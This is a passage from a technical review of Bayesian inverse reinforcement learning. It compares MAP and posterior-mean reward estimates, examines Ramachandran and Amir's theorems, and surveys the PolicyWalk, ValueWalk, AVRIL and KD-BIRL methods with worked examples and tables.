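At α = 5 the most probable explanation is that the person is indifferent, so an apprentice using the MAP estimate or the median has no reason to prefer either direction. The posterior mean does reflect that the person is about 22,000 times as likely to prefer the café as the library. This is a reason to turn left, because turning left does no harm if the person is indifferent.

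The MAP estimate has a further problem when the posterior is continuous, because the highest peak may contain little probability. Suppose the posterior over the value gap between two options is a mixture of two normal distributions, one with weight 0.2, mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other with weight 0.8, mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The density is about 0.84 at the narrow peak and 0.32 at the broad one, so the MAP estimate is close to −1. But the posterior mean is 0.6, and the gap is positive with probability 0.67.

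Ramachandran and Amir reject the MAP estimate for this reason, saying that the posterior typically has several peaks. Choi and Kim's proof that $Q^*$ is a convex function of the reward helps explain how several peaks can arise. It implies that the logarithm of the Boltzmann likelihood is a difference of two convex functions, which can have many peaks. At the junction, $Q^*$ is linear and there is only one peak under a uniform or Gaussian prior. But in the four-state example from 2007, a high reward in any of three states would explain the policy, and the posterior could have a peak for each explanation. Several peaks also make the MAP estimate hard to find, and Choi and Kim's gradient method may stop at a lower one.

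### The case for the MAP estimate

Choi and Kim still prefer the MAP estimate. They object that the mean averages over all rewards, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the behaviour, and may therefore lead to a policy that contradicts the demonstrations.

The posterior mean can lead to a different policy from the expert's, as in an example with five states in a row and γ = 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always takes the first action. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and has to infer the two at the ends. Under the posterior mean, the best action in the leftmost state is the second one, which the expert never takes. The optimal policy under the MAP estimate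 is the same as the expert's.

Choi and Kim stress that they centred the prior on the true rewards, but they also required both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This removes about two thirds of each Gaussian, and the parts that remain have means of 0.47 and 0.54. If a move off either end leaves the agent in place, the expert's action in the leftmost state is optimal only when the left reward is at most 0.26 times the right one. The prior mean is therefore well outside that range, and the demonstrations don't move it far enough. The peak of the prior stays at the true rewards, which helps the MAP estimate. This explains only part of the difference, because under a uniform prior the mean still goes wrong in two states and the MAP estimate in none.

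The example also depends on α being finite. The rewards that make a policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average of such rewards satisfies them too. If α were very large, almost all of the posterior would be on these rewards, so its mean would be one of them. With a smaller α, the learner allows that the expert's action may have been a mistake. If the prior and the likelihood are right, departing from the demonstrations can then give a higher expected reward than following them.

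Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on the gridworlds described earlier. The table gives the value lost by the resulting policies, averaged over 10 sets of demonstrations.

| Grid and number of unknown weights | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
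| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The MAP policy had a lower loss in seven of the eight comparisons. The posterior mean was closer to the true weights on all four problems with the uniform prior, but the MAP estimate was closer with the Gaussian prior, though only slightly.

These results support using the MAP estimate in practice, but they are weaker evidence about the exact mean. The simulated expert followed an optimal policy, which the Boltzmann likelihood doesn't describe, and the mean came from a finite run of a sampling algorithm. Either could account for some of the difference.

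### The best policy under an uncertain reward

An apprentice needs a policy, and here Ramachandran and Amir have a separate argument for the mean. It starts from the formula behind Ng and Russell's optimality condition, $V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy π. The entry of the inverse matrix for states $s$ and $s'$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ when starting from $s$, with later visits discounted. Call it $w_\pi(s, s')$. These numbers depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so the value is linear in $R$ and the expectation passes straight through:

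$$E\big[V^\pi(s, R)\big] = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s, s')\, E[R(s')] = V^\pi(s, \bar R)$$

The expected value of any policy is therefore its value under the mean reward $\bar R$. Some policy is optimal for $\bar R$ in every state at once, and by this equation it also has the highest expected value in every state. The learner can find it by solving a single MDP, however complicated the posterior is. This is the main content of their Theorem 3.

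The optimal value $V^*$ isn't linear in the reward, because the best policy changes with the reward. The expected loss in state $s$ from following the policy that is optimal for the mean reward $\bar R$ is $E[V^*(s, R)] - V^*(s, \bar R)$. This is also what the apprentice could gain on average by learning the true reward. In the three-candidate example with α = 1, someone who knew the person's preference would get 0.66 on average, and the apprentice who turns left gets 0.58. The difference of 0.08 is the probability that the person prefers the library.

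*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the result to an apprentice whose environment may differ from the expert's in its transitions and discount factor. The apprentice may also have to keep some cost within a budget. Planning with the mean reward still minimises the average loss, because the value of a policy is linear in the reward under any transitions and the budget doesn't depend on the reward. When rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well favour different policies in the new environment, the prior determines their relative weights in the mean.

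Both results assume the apprentice chooses its policy once. If it could ask questions or watch the expert again, a policy that gathered information first might do better.

### Does the theorem hold for every norm?

Ramachandran and Amir claim more than this. They collect the losses in all states into a vector and measure its size by a $p$-norm:

$$L_p(R, \pi) = \|V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)\|_p$$

This is the sum of the losses for $p = 1$, the square root of the sum of their squares for $p = 2$, and the largest single loss for $p = \infty$. Theorem 3 states that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss for all $p$. The proof shows that this policy maximises the expected value in each state, then goes straight to the conclusion.

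The step is valid for $p = 1$ because no loss is negative, so the norm is a plain sum, and minimizing each expected loss minimizes the expected sum. For other norms, the proof doesn't justify the step, and a small example constructed for this report shows that the claim is false.

Suppose there are two states, each with two exits, and two equally likely reward functions, A and B. The agent receives the reward for the exit it takes and nothing afterwards.

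| State | Exit | Payment under A | Payment under B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | d | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward takes exits a and c. If A is true, its only loss is 1 in state 2, where exit d would have given a reward of 1. If B is true, its only loss is 1 in state 1. The loss vector has a single non-zero entry of 1 in both cases, so the expected loss is 1 in every norm.

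Now take exits a and d. This policy is perfect under A, but under B it loses 1 in state 1 and 1.2 in state 2. Half of the norm of $(1, 1.2)$ is its expected loss:

| Policy | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c), optimal for the mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, d) | 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.6 |

The mean's policy wins for $p = 1$ and loses for the other two. In this example it loses for every $p$ above about 1.16. The reason is that these norms charge less for two losses that occur together than for the same losses on separate occasions. The policy (a, d) gambles on A in both states, so its failures coincide, while (a, c) fails in one state whichever reward is true. (In a model with rewards on states alone, each exit would lead to a state that pays once. This multiplies all the losses by γ and leaves the comparison as it is.)

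The error matters little in practice. An apprentice usually starts in one state, possibly drawn at random, and is meant to achieve a high expected return from there. The theorem holds for this objective because it is a weighted sum over states. Ramachandran and Amir also used the 1-norm to measure policy loss in their experiments.

### What the mean leaves out

Even where the theorem holds, it concerns only average performance. Consider the indoor-outdoor example with unlimited data and Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1. For an apprentice with γ = 0.5, the posterior mean found earlier (0.45 for staying in, 0.05 for going in, −0.49 for waiting) makes going in better than waiting by 0.74. But waiting is better if the reward for staying in exceeds the reward for going in by more than 2.25. The difference between those two rewards has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1.28, so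 there is a 7 per cent chance that going in is the wrong choice. A learner that keeps only the mean can't distinguish this from a case in which going in is certainly right.

A reward function with large values can also have a large effect on the mean, even if it is improbable. Suppose a learner gives probability 0.9 to a reward under which the café is better by 1, and 0.1 to a reward under which the library is better by 20. The mean favours the library by 1.1, although the learner is 90 per cent sure that the café is better. If both rewards are on a common scale, the learner should go to the library, because wrongly choosing the café would lose 20 and wrongly choosing the library would lose only 1. But the scale comes largely from the prior and the assumed α.

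One response is to rescale all rewards to the same size before averaging them. Brown and Niekum fix the total size of the feature weights for a related reason: rescaling the reward could otherwise make a policy's loss any positive number. If the learner in the example rescales both gaps to 1, the mean favours the café by 0.8 and the apprentice goes there instead. The rescaling reverses the decision even though each candidate still ranks policies the same way. Adding a constant or a shaping term to each candidate wouldn't reverse the decision in the environment where the learner watched the expert, because the mean would change by the average of those terms, which is itself a constant or a shaping term.

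The posterior mean may also be a reward function that nobody has. Suppose an observer knows that half of people strongly prefer the café at the junction and half strongly prefer the library, with a reward gap of 4 either way. Before the observer has watched a particular person, the mean reward for that person is the same for both places. With α = 1, an indifferent person would make the same choice on two successive visits half the time, while a person with either strong preference would do so 96 per cent of the time. The mean correctly implies that an apprentice with no further information might as well choose either place, but someone who used it to predict behaviour or describe what the person wants would be badly wrong.

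### Planning for the worst tenth

A cautious apprentice can use the spread of the posterior directly by maximising conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 10 per cent level, CVaR is a policy's average return over the tenth of the posterior where that policy does worst. If one exit returns 0.5 for certain and another returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1, the risky exit has the higher mean, 0.6, but its CVaR is −3, so the apprentice takes the safe exit.

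*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this rule with planning for the mean on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares. The learner saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each, from an expert with α = 2. The experiment used samples from the exact posterior, obtained with a method called ValueWalk, and two approximations to it, one from the paper's own method, QVIRL, and one from an earlier method, AVRIL. The table gives returns on a scale where a random policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 100 under the true reward. The last two columns show how every policy performs on the ValueWalk samples.

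| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return under the posterior | Mean return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

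(Returns under the posterior can exceed 100 because some of its rewards offer more than the true one.)

With the exact posterior, the policy optimized for the posterior mean has the highest average return, as Theorem 3 implies. Switching to CVaR lowers the average return by 4.4 points and raises the return in the worst tenth by 2.2. With QVIRL, the switch lowers the average by 16.8 points and raises the return in the worst tenth by only 0.7. Both gains are smaller than the standard errors of the returns, which are between 2 and 4 points, so the more cautious objective helped little here.

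*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but in its figures for AVRIL, CVaR raised the return by 59 points under the true reward and by 22 under the posterior. Theorem 3 doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the mean of the true posterior and AVRIL approximates that posterior poorly. A cautious rule such as CVaR may reduce the losses when the learner's posterior is badly wrong.

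The last row shows how different a policy can look to someone who doesn't know the reward. The demonstrations covered at most 25 squares, and the optimal policy doesn't avoid the others, some of which could have had very negative rewards as far as the learner knew.

Planning with the CVaR of the return has a weakness that planning with the mean doesn't. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to one candidate reward function leaves its best policy unchanged, but it could move the candidate out of the worst tenth and so change the apprentice's choice. Only the prior constrains such constants, so the prior partly determines which reward functions count as the worst.

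### Bounding the loss of a chosen policy

The constants cancel if the learner considers a policy's loss instead of its return. Brown and Niekum use the loss to estimate how bad a given policy might be. The policy can come from any source, including the mean reward, the MAP estimate or a programmer's own rules.

They draw $N$ rewards from the posterior and compute the policy's loss $V^*(R_i) - V^\pi(R_i)$ under each. The quantity they want is the value at risk at a level η such as 0.95, which is the loss that the policy stays within with probability η. (They call this level α, which has another meaning here.) Sorting the losses and taking the one at position $0.95N$ would give an estimate, but a finite sample might place it too low. They therefore move further up the list, to position

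$$k = \Big\lceil N\eta + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\eta(1-\eta)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\rceil$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 samples and η = 0.95, the bound is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. The formula treats the samples as independent. Successive samples from the Markov chain they use are usually correlated, so the real confidence may be lower.

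On 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds, Brown and Niekum compared their bound with an older guarantee by Syed and Schapire that doesn't use a posterior. After one demonstration, their bound at the 0.95 level exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average, compared with 142.59 for the older guarantee. After nine demonstrations, the figures were 0.13 and 47.53. The older guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as theirs was after one. The true loss stayed below their bound in 98 per cent of trials.

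A driving simulation shows why the posterior helps. Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random and never hit another car, then ranked three policies by their possible loss. For comparison, they computed a worst-case bound by assuming that the whole reward depends on the feature on which the policy and the demonstration differ most.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95 bound from the posterior |
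|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy keeps to the right lane, and so its lane use differs from the demonstration's more than any other policy differs from the demonstration in any respect. The posterior gives little weight to a reward that depends only on lanes, since the demonstrator repeatedly chose actions that avoided cars.

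These bounds are only as reliable as the posterior. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the learner assumed α = 50, the true loss often exceeded the bound.

The learner can also use the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red squares, one demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. The most likely reward made red only slightly worse, and its optimal policy crossed red squares. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy's action in one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 0.99 bound, until no change reduced it. The final policy went around the red squares.

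Brown and colleagues compute the bound for each starting state and ask the expert what to do in the state where it is highest. They stop when the highest bound falls below a chosen threshold. An alternative is to ask about the state where the expert's action is most uncertain. In one of their grids, the learner using that rule asked its second question about a square from which the agent had to cross blue squares, so it could learn little from the answer about how to reduce its loss. Using the bound, the learner asked about a square next to an avoidable yellow one.

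### A mean that needs no sampling

Lazzati and Metelli keep the mean but question the usual uniform prior. They prove that a prior that weights all rewards between −1 and 1 equally can weight policies unequally. In a simple example with two rooms, each with its own reward, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other room. If one room has a higher reward, the optimal policy is to go to that room and stay there. Always staying in the current room is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, so that policy has probability zero under the uniform prior.

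Their alternative puts bounds on state values and shortfalls instead of on the rewards. In the rearranged Bellman equation, a reward is a term that depends only on the state values, minus the action's shortfall $\delta(s, a)$, and a fully known Boltzmann policy fixes only the shortfall. Under the new prior, the state values are uniform between two bounds of equal size and opposite sign, so they average to zero and the first term disappears. The mean reward is therefore $-\delta(s, a)$. Multiplied by α, this becomes

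$$\alpha \bar R(s, a) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)}$$

Lazzati and Metelli call this mean a reward centroid. Computing it requires neither sampling nor solving the MDP. The learner counts how often the expert took each action, replaces very small frequencies with a minimum to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and applies the formula. In states it never saw the expert visit, it assigns the lowest possible reward to every action. α affects only the scale of the result, so it doesn't change the apprentice's policy.

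In the indoor-outdoor example, the centroid is the reward that the Laplace prior selected earlier, which explains the behaviour entirely by a dislike of waiting.

Treating all policies as equally likely in advance also has a drawback, because the expert's action in one room then gives no information about its action in the other. Under the uniform prior on room rewards, seeing the expert stay in one room is evidence that it would return there from the other. The learner can draw this conclusion because of the bias that Lazzati and Metelli remove. They present their prior as a mathematical device for cases without other knowledge, and don't claim that real rewards follow it.

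In their simulations, an expert on a 10-by-10 grid moved right for a few steps and stopped. The new environment reversed all the directions, so the action that used to move right moved left. An apprentice that planned with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited, much like a policy designed to match the expert's frequencies of states and actions. An apprentice that understood the expert's goal as reaching a particular square would have had no reason to value the old actions for their own sake.

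The formula requires this prior and a policy that the learner knows or can estimate well in every state. Ramachandran and Amir found the mean hard to derive even with a uniform prior on the rewards, and estimated it by averaging samples from the posterior.

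## Computing the posterior

Drawing the samples needed to estimate the mean has long been the main obstacle to using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on anything larger than a small grid.

### Why there is no formula

The posterior depends on the reward function through $Q^*$. Under a fixed policy, action values are linear in the rewards. $Q^*$ uses the best policy for each reward function, so it is piecewise linear, and the pieces meet where the best policy changes. In the indoor-outdoor example, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of $x$ indoors and $y$ outdoors, going in is worth $0.9(x - y)$ more than waiting when $x$ is larger. When $y$ is larger, waiting is worth $9(y - x)$ more than going in, because the agent then stays outdoors permanently. An MDP with $N$ states and $k$ actions has $k^N$ deterministic policies that could each contribute a piece.

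The softmax puts exponentials of these pieces into a ratio, and $p(D)$ is the integral of the result over $N$ dimensions. This integral has no closed form except in a few special cases. Numerical integration on a grid is also impractical, since trying ten values for each of 100 rewards would take $10^{100}$ evaluations.

Each evaluation also takes a lot of computation. The prior density can be computed from $R$ alone, but the likelihood requires $Q^*$, so the learner has to solve the MDP for every reward function it considers. In a large environment this means training a neural network by reinforcement learning. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one such training run can easily take hours and that sampling would require thousands of them.

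Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral. It builds a random walk through the space of reward functions that, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. To decide whether to take a step, the learner needs only the ratio of the posterior densities at the proposed and current points, and $p(D)$ cancels in that ratio. The learner still has to solve the MDP for each proposed reward function.

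### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir call their sampler PolicyWalk. It restricts the rewards to a grid with spacing δ and one dimension per state, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random grid point $R$ and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until there are none.
2. Choose a neighbouring point $\tilde R$ at random, which raises or lowers one state's reward by δ.
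3. Compute the action values of the old policy π under the new reward $\tilde R$.
4. If some action now beats the one π takes, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise keep π.
5. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\; p(\tilde R \mid D) / p(R \mid D)\}$, and otherwise stay at $R$ with the old policy.
6. Return to step 2, and average the visited rewards at the end.

Steps 3 and 4 avoid most of the planning. As long as π is optimal, its action values are the optimal ones, and they are linear in the rewards. Raising the reward of state $s'$ by δ then raises the value of state $s$ by $\delta\, w_\pi(s, s')$, where $w_\pi$ is the discounted number of visits defined in the last section. When the optimal policy changes, the new one usually differs from the old one in only a few states, so policy iteration needs only a few rounds.

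Suppose both rewards in the indoor-outdoor example are 0.2 and the current policy is to go in, which ties with waiting. The sampler proposes raising the outdoor reward to 0.3. Under the old policy, going in is now worth $0.3 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.1$, while waiting one step and then going in is worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 2.1 = 2.19$. The old policy is no longer optimal, and policy iteration finds that waiting forever is worth 3. With α = 1 and a uniform prior, the probability of one observed entry falls from 0.5 to 0.29, so the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.58. After ten observed entries, it would accept with probability 0.004. With the likelihood as printed in 2007, which lacks the softmax denominator, it would always accept the move because the value of going in rises from 2.0 to 2.1.

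Each PolicyWalk move changes only one of the $N$ rewards, by one grid point, and a random walk needs roughly $m^2$ moves to travel $m$ grid points. With 100 states and a spacing of 0.1, moving every reward from −1 to 1 would take about 40,000 proposals, even if the sampler accepted all of them. Successive samples are therefore almost identical, and thousands of them may carry no more information than a few independent ones.

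### The 2007 experiments

PolicyWalk produced the earlier results on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. In those tests, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the resulting policy lost less value. The expert with limited lookahead still planned almost as far ahead as the horizon, so the tests don't show how well the method performs when the expert is very short-sighted.

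Comparing lost value is fairer than comparing distance from the true rewards. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error if the model is right, which gives it an advantage on distance, and Ng and Russell's program was never meant to estimate the size of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir don't report α, the grid spacing or the number of samples, so it is hard to judge whether the chains ran long enough in the larger MDPs.

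They also checked the samples themselves in an MDP with 16 states. They generated many reward functions, kept those under which the simulated expert produced the observed trajectory, and plotted the rewards of two states against each other. The plot looked very similar to one made from PolicyWalk's samples. The check is useful because it simulates the expert directly instead of relying on the likelihood formula. But they compared only two of the 16 rewards, by eye, in a problem far smaller than the largest they attempted.

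### The fast-mixing guarantee

A chain mixes rapidly if the number of steps it needs to get close to its target distribution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Theorem 4 claims this for PolicyWalk with a uniform prior. The proof applies a result of Applegate and Kannan from 1993 about random walks on a grid inside a cube. Let the cube have $n$ dimensions and half-width $d$, and let $f$ be the logarithm of the target density. Suppose that for all points $x$ and $y$ in the cube and all λ between 0 and 1,

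$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, \|x - y\|_\infty, \qquad f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \ge \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(y) - \beta$$

Then the walk comes within ε of its target in $O(n^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2\beta} \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon})$ steps. $L$ limits how steep $f$ is, and β limits how far it departs from being concave. The factor $e^{2\beta}$ allows for the time the walk may need to cross between separate peaks, which a concave $f$ does not have.

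For the 2007 likelihood, $f(R) = \alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)$. Ramachandran and Amir compare this with the same sum under an arbitrary fixed policy, which is linear in $R$ and therefore concave. All action values lie between $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $N$ demonstrations, as the proof implicitly assumes, the two sums differ by at most

$$\beta = \frac{2 \alpha N R_{max}}{1 - \gamma}$$

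The bound on the number of steps therefore contains the factor $\exp\big(4 \alpha N R_{max} / (1-\gamma)\big)$, which grows exponentially with the number of states $N$. With 100 states, $R_{max} = 1$, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about $10^{1737}$. To remove this growth, the theorem assumes that $R_{max}$ is of order $1/N$. Then β stays constant, $L$ is of order $N$, and the number of steps is $O(N^2 \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon})$.

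(The proof obtains $L$ by dividing by the largest possible distance between two rewards, which doesn't limit the slope between nearby ones. The result is still right, because changing every reward by at most $t$ changes every action value by at most $t/(1-\gamma)$.)

Even under this assumption, the hidden constant is large. With $R_{max} = 1/N$, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exponential factor is $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

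As the section on α explained, shrinking the rewards while α stays fixed weakens the evidence, and scaling up the mean reward afterwards doesn't restore it. The following analysis, which is not in Ramachandran and Amir's paper, puts a limit on the total effect of the data. If $R_{max} = c/N$, the log-likelihood of all $N$ demonstrations together lies between $-\alpha c/(1-\gamma)$ and $\alpha c/(1-\gamma)$. The data can therefore change the relative density of two reward functions by a factor of at most

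$$\exp\Big(\frac{2 \alpha c}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

however many states there are. (The full softmax at most doubles the exponent.) With α = c = 1 and γ = 0.9 this factor is about $5 \times 10^8$, which sounds like a lot, but it has to cover the evidence from $N$ demonstrations about $N$ unknown rewards. Each demonstration contributes a factor of at most 1.22 with 100 states and 1.002 with 10,000.

Raising α in proportion to $N$ would restore the original posterior, but β would then grow with $N$ too, and the exponential factor would return. Theorem 4 therefore guarantees fast mixing only where the data have a bounded total effect. PolicyWalk may still mix quickly in other cases, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of steps.

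### Sampling action values instead of rewards

Bajgar and colleagues measured how slow PolicyWalk is in practice and proposed an alternative called ValueWalk. To get from rewards to action values the learner has to plan, but the reverse takes only one application of the Bellman equation:

$$R(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s') \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Every table of action values is optimal for exactly one reward function, so the learner can sample action values without solving an MDP. At each step, it uses the action values to compute the likelihood and the implied rewards to compute the prior. In the indoor-outdoor example, if the proposed action values are 10 for staying in, 9 for going in and 8.1 for waiting, the implied rewards are $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ and $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$.

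The change of variables needs a correction, because equal volumes of action values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards. Write the equation above as $R = (I - \gamma \bar P) Q$, where $\bar P$ contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the best action in the next state. The prior density of $Q$ is then

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma \bar P) Q\big) \det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

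In the example, the determinant is 0.1 where going in is the better action and 0.01 where waiting is better. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. In this example, however, leaving it out would multiply the prior odds that waiting is better by ten, so a learner with little data should keep it.

Computing the posterior density from the action values requires no planning, so the learner can also compute the density's gradient once a softmax replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that pushes the current point in a random direction and then moves it in many small steps, using the gradient to adjust its velocity. The resulting proposals are far from the starting point but still likely to be accepted.

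Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk with HMC to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table shows how many seconds each method needed per effective sample, meaning enough correlated samples to carry as much information as one independent sample.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
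| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, HMC alone made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and working with values multiplied its speed by another 24. At these rates 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. On the smallest grid the two methods' samples were statistically indistinguishable, so the gain in speed did not reduce accuracy there.

The samples from that grid also show why a learner might want the whole distribution. The expert started in the top left corner and headed for the top right, where the episode ended with a reward of 10, while avoiding a square with a reward of −30. The posterior allowed the final square to have a mildly negative reward, but only if the other squares were negative too, since the expert might have been trying to escape them. The rewards of different squares were sometimes tightly correlated and the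 distribution had sharp edges, so neither an independent estimate for each square nor a normal distribution would have described it well.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs action values. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. The apprentice came close to expert performance with 15 demonstrations, but sampling took between 2 and 19 hours even though the networks had at most two layers of 24 units.

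### Fitting a distribution with AVRIL

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts their parameters until one of them is as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If $q(R)$ is the approximation, minimising its divergence from the posterior is equivalent to maximising

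$$E_q\big[\log p(D \mid R)\big] - KL\big(q(R) \,\|\, p(R)\big)$$

The first term is larger for distributions under which the demonstrations are likely, and the second penalises departures from the prior. But computing the first term still requires $Q^*$ for every reward function drawn from $q$.

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, avoids this by training two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other outputs a single set of action values $Q_\theta$. For each observed transition from $(s, a)$ to $(s', a')$, the objective adds

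$$\log \frac{e^{\alpha Q_\theta(s, a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q_\theta(s, b)}} - KL\big(q(R(s,a)) \,\|\, p(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q_\theta(s, a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s', a')\big)$$

Training on the first term alone would only teach the learner to copy the expert's actions. The last term connects the two networks by requiring the reward implied by the action values to be probable under $q$, and λ sets the strength of this requirement. The learner doesn't have to solve an MDP or know the transition probabilities. It needs only recorded transitions. Chan and van der Schaar had medicine in mind, where researchers have records of doctors' decisions but can't let an untrained policy experiment on patients. On the control tasks above, AVRIL finished in one to five minutes.

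In exchange for this speed, AVRIL ties its reward distribution to a single estimate of the action values, whereas the true posterior accounts for all the action values that could explain the demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that learning the reward distribution and the action values together is theoretically suspect, since a set of action values belongs to one reward function and not to a distribution.

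A short calculation, which is in neither their paper nor the later criticisms of it, shows how much depends on λ. Take one observed transition and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and suppose the implied reward equals the mean of $q$. The terms that involve the standard deviation σ of $q$ are then

$$(1 - \lambda) \log \sigma - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}$$

This expression is highest at $\sigma = \tau\sqrt{1 - \lambda}$ if λ is below 1, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero if λ is above 1. Observing the same transition again adds the same terms, so σ doesn't change. The reported uncertainty therefore comes from λ and the prior, not from the amount of data. A mismatch between the implied reward and the mean of $q$ would increase σ, and the threshold at λ = 1 moves if the terms enter the sum a different number of times.

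Experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show the same pattern in a 3-by-3 grid with a version of AVRIL that is given the transition probabilities. At λ = 0.1, the approximation essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, where samples from the exact posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight squares.

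AVRIL's predictions were also overconfident when it had little data. Bajgar and colleagues report that in the spacecraft task, its average log probability for the expert's actions started at about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00005, even though there were only four actions to choose from. The original version also learns only from recorded transitions, and in their 3-by-3 grid the expert never entered the −30 square, so AVRIL's posterior for that square's reward stayed at the prior. To infer that the expert was avoiding the square, a learner would need the information that the square was on the shortest route.

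### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

Another way to avoid planning is to estimate the likelihood from examples. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the learner has records of experts whose reward functions are known. For instance, a hospital's clinical notes may state what each treatment was meant to achieve, and the learner's task is to infer a new clinician's goals from a few cases.

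Let the records be $(s_j, a_j, R_j)$. The estimated probability of seeing the new expert take action $a$ in state $s$ under a candidate reward $R$ is

$$\hat p(s, a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a), (s_j, a_j)\big)\, K'\big(R, R_j\big)}{\sum_l K'\big(R, R_l\big)}$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are Gaussian functions that are larger the closer their two arguments are. The formula gives most weight to experts whose rewards resemble the candidate and measures how often they did something similar. It needs neither α nor $Q^*$, so the learner can evaluate it at every step of a sampler without planning. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the true reward and those equivalent to it, and they report that this happens with fewer demonstrations than earlier methods need.

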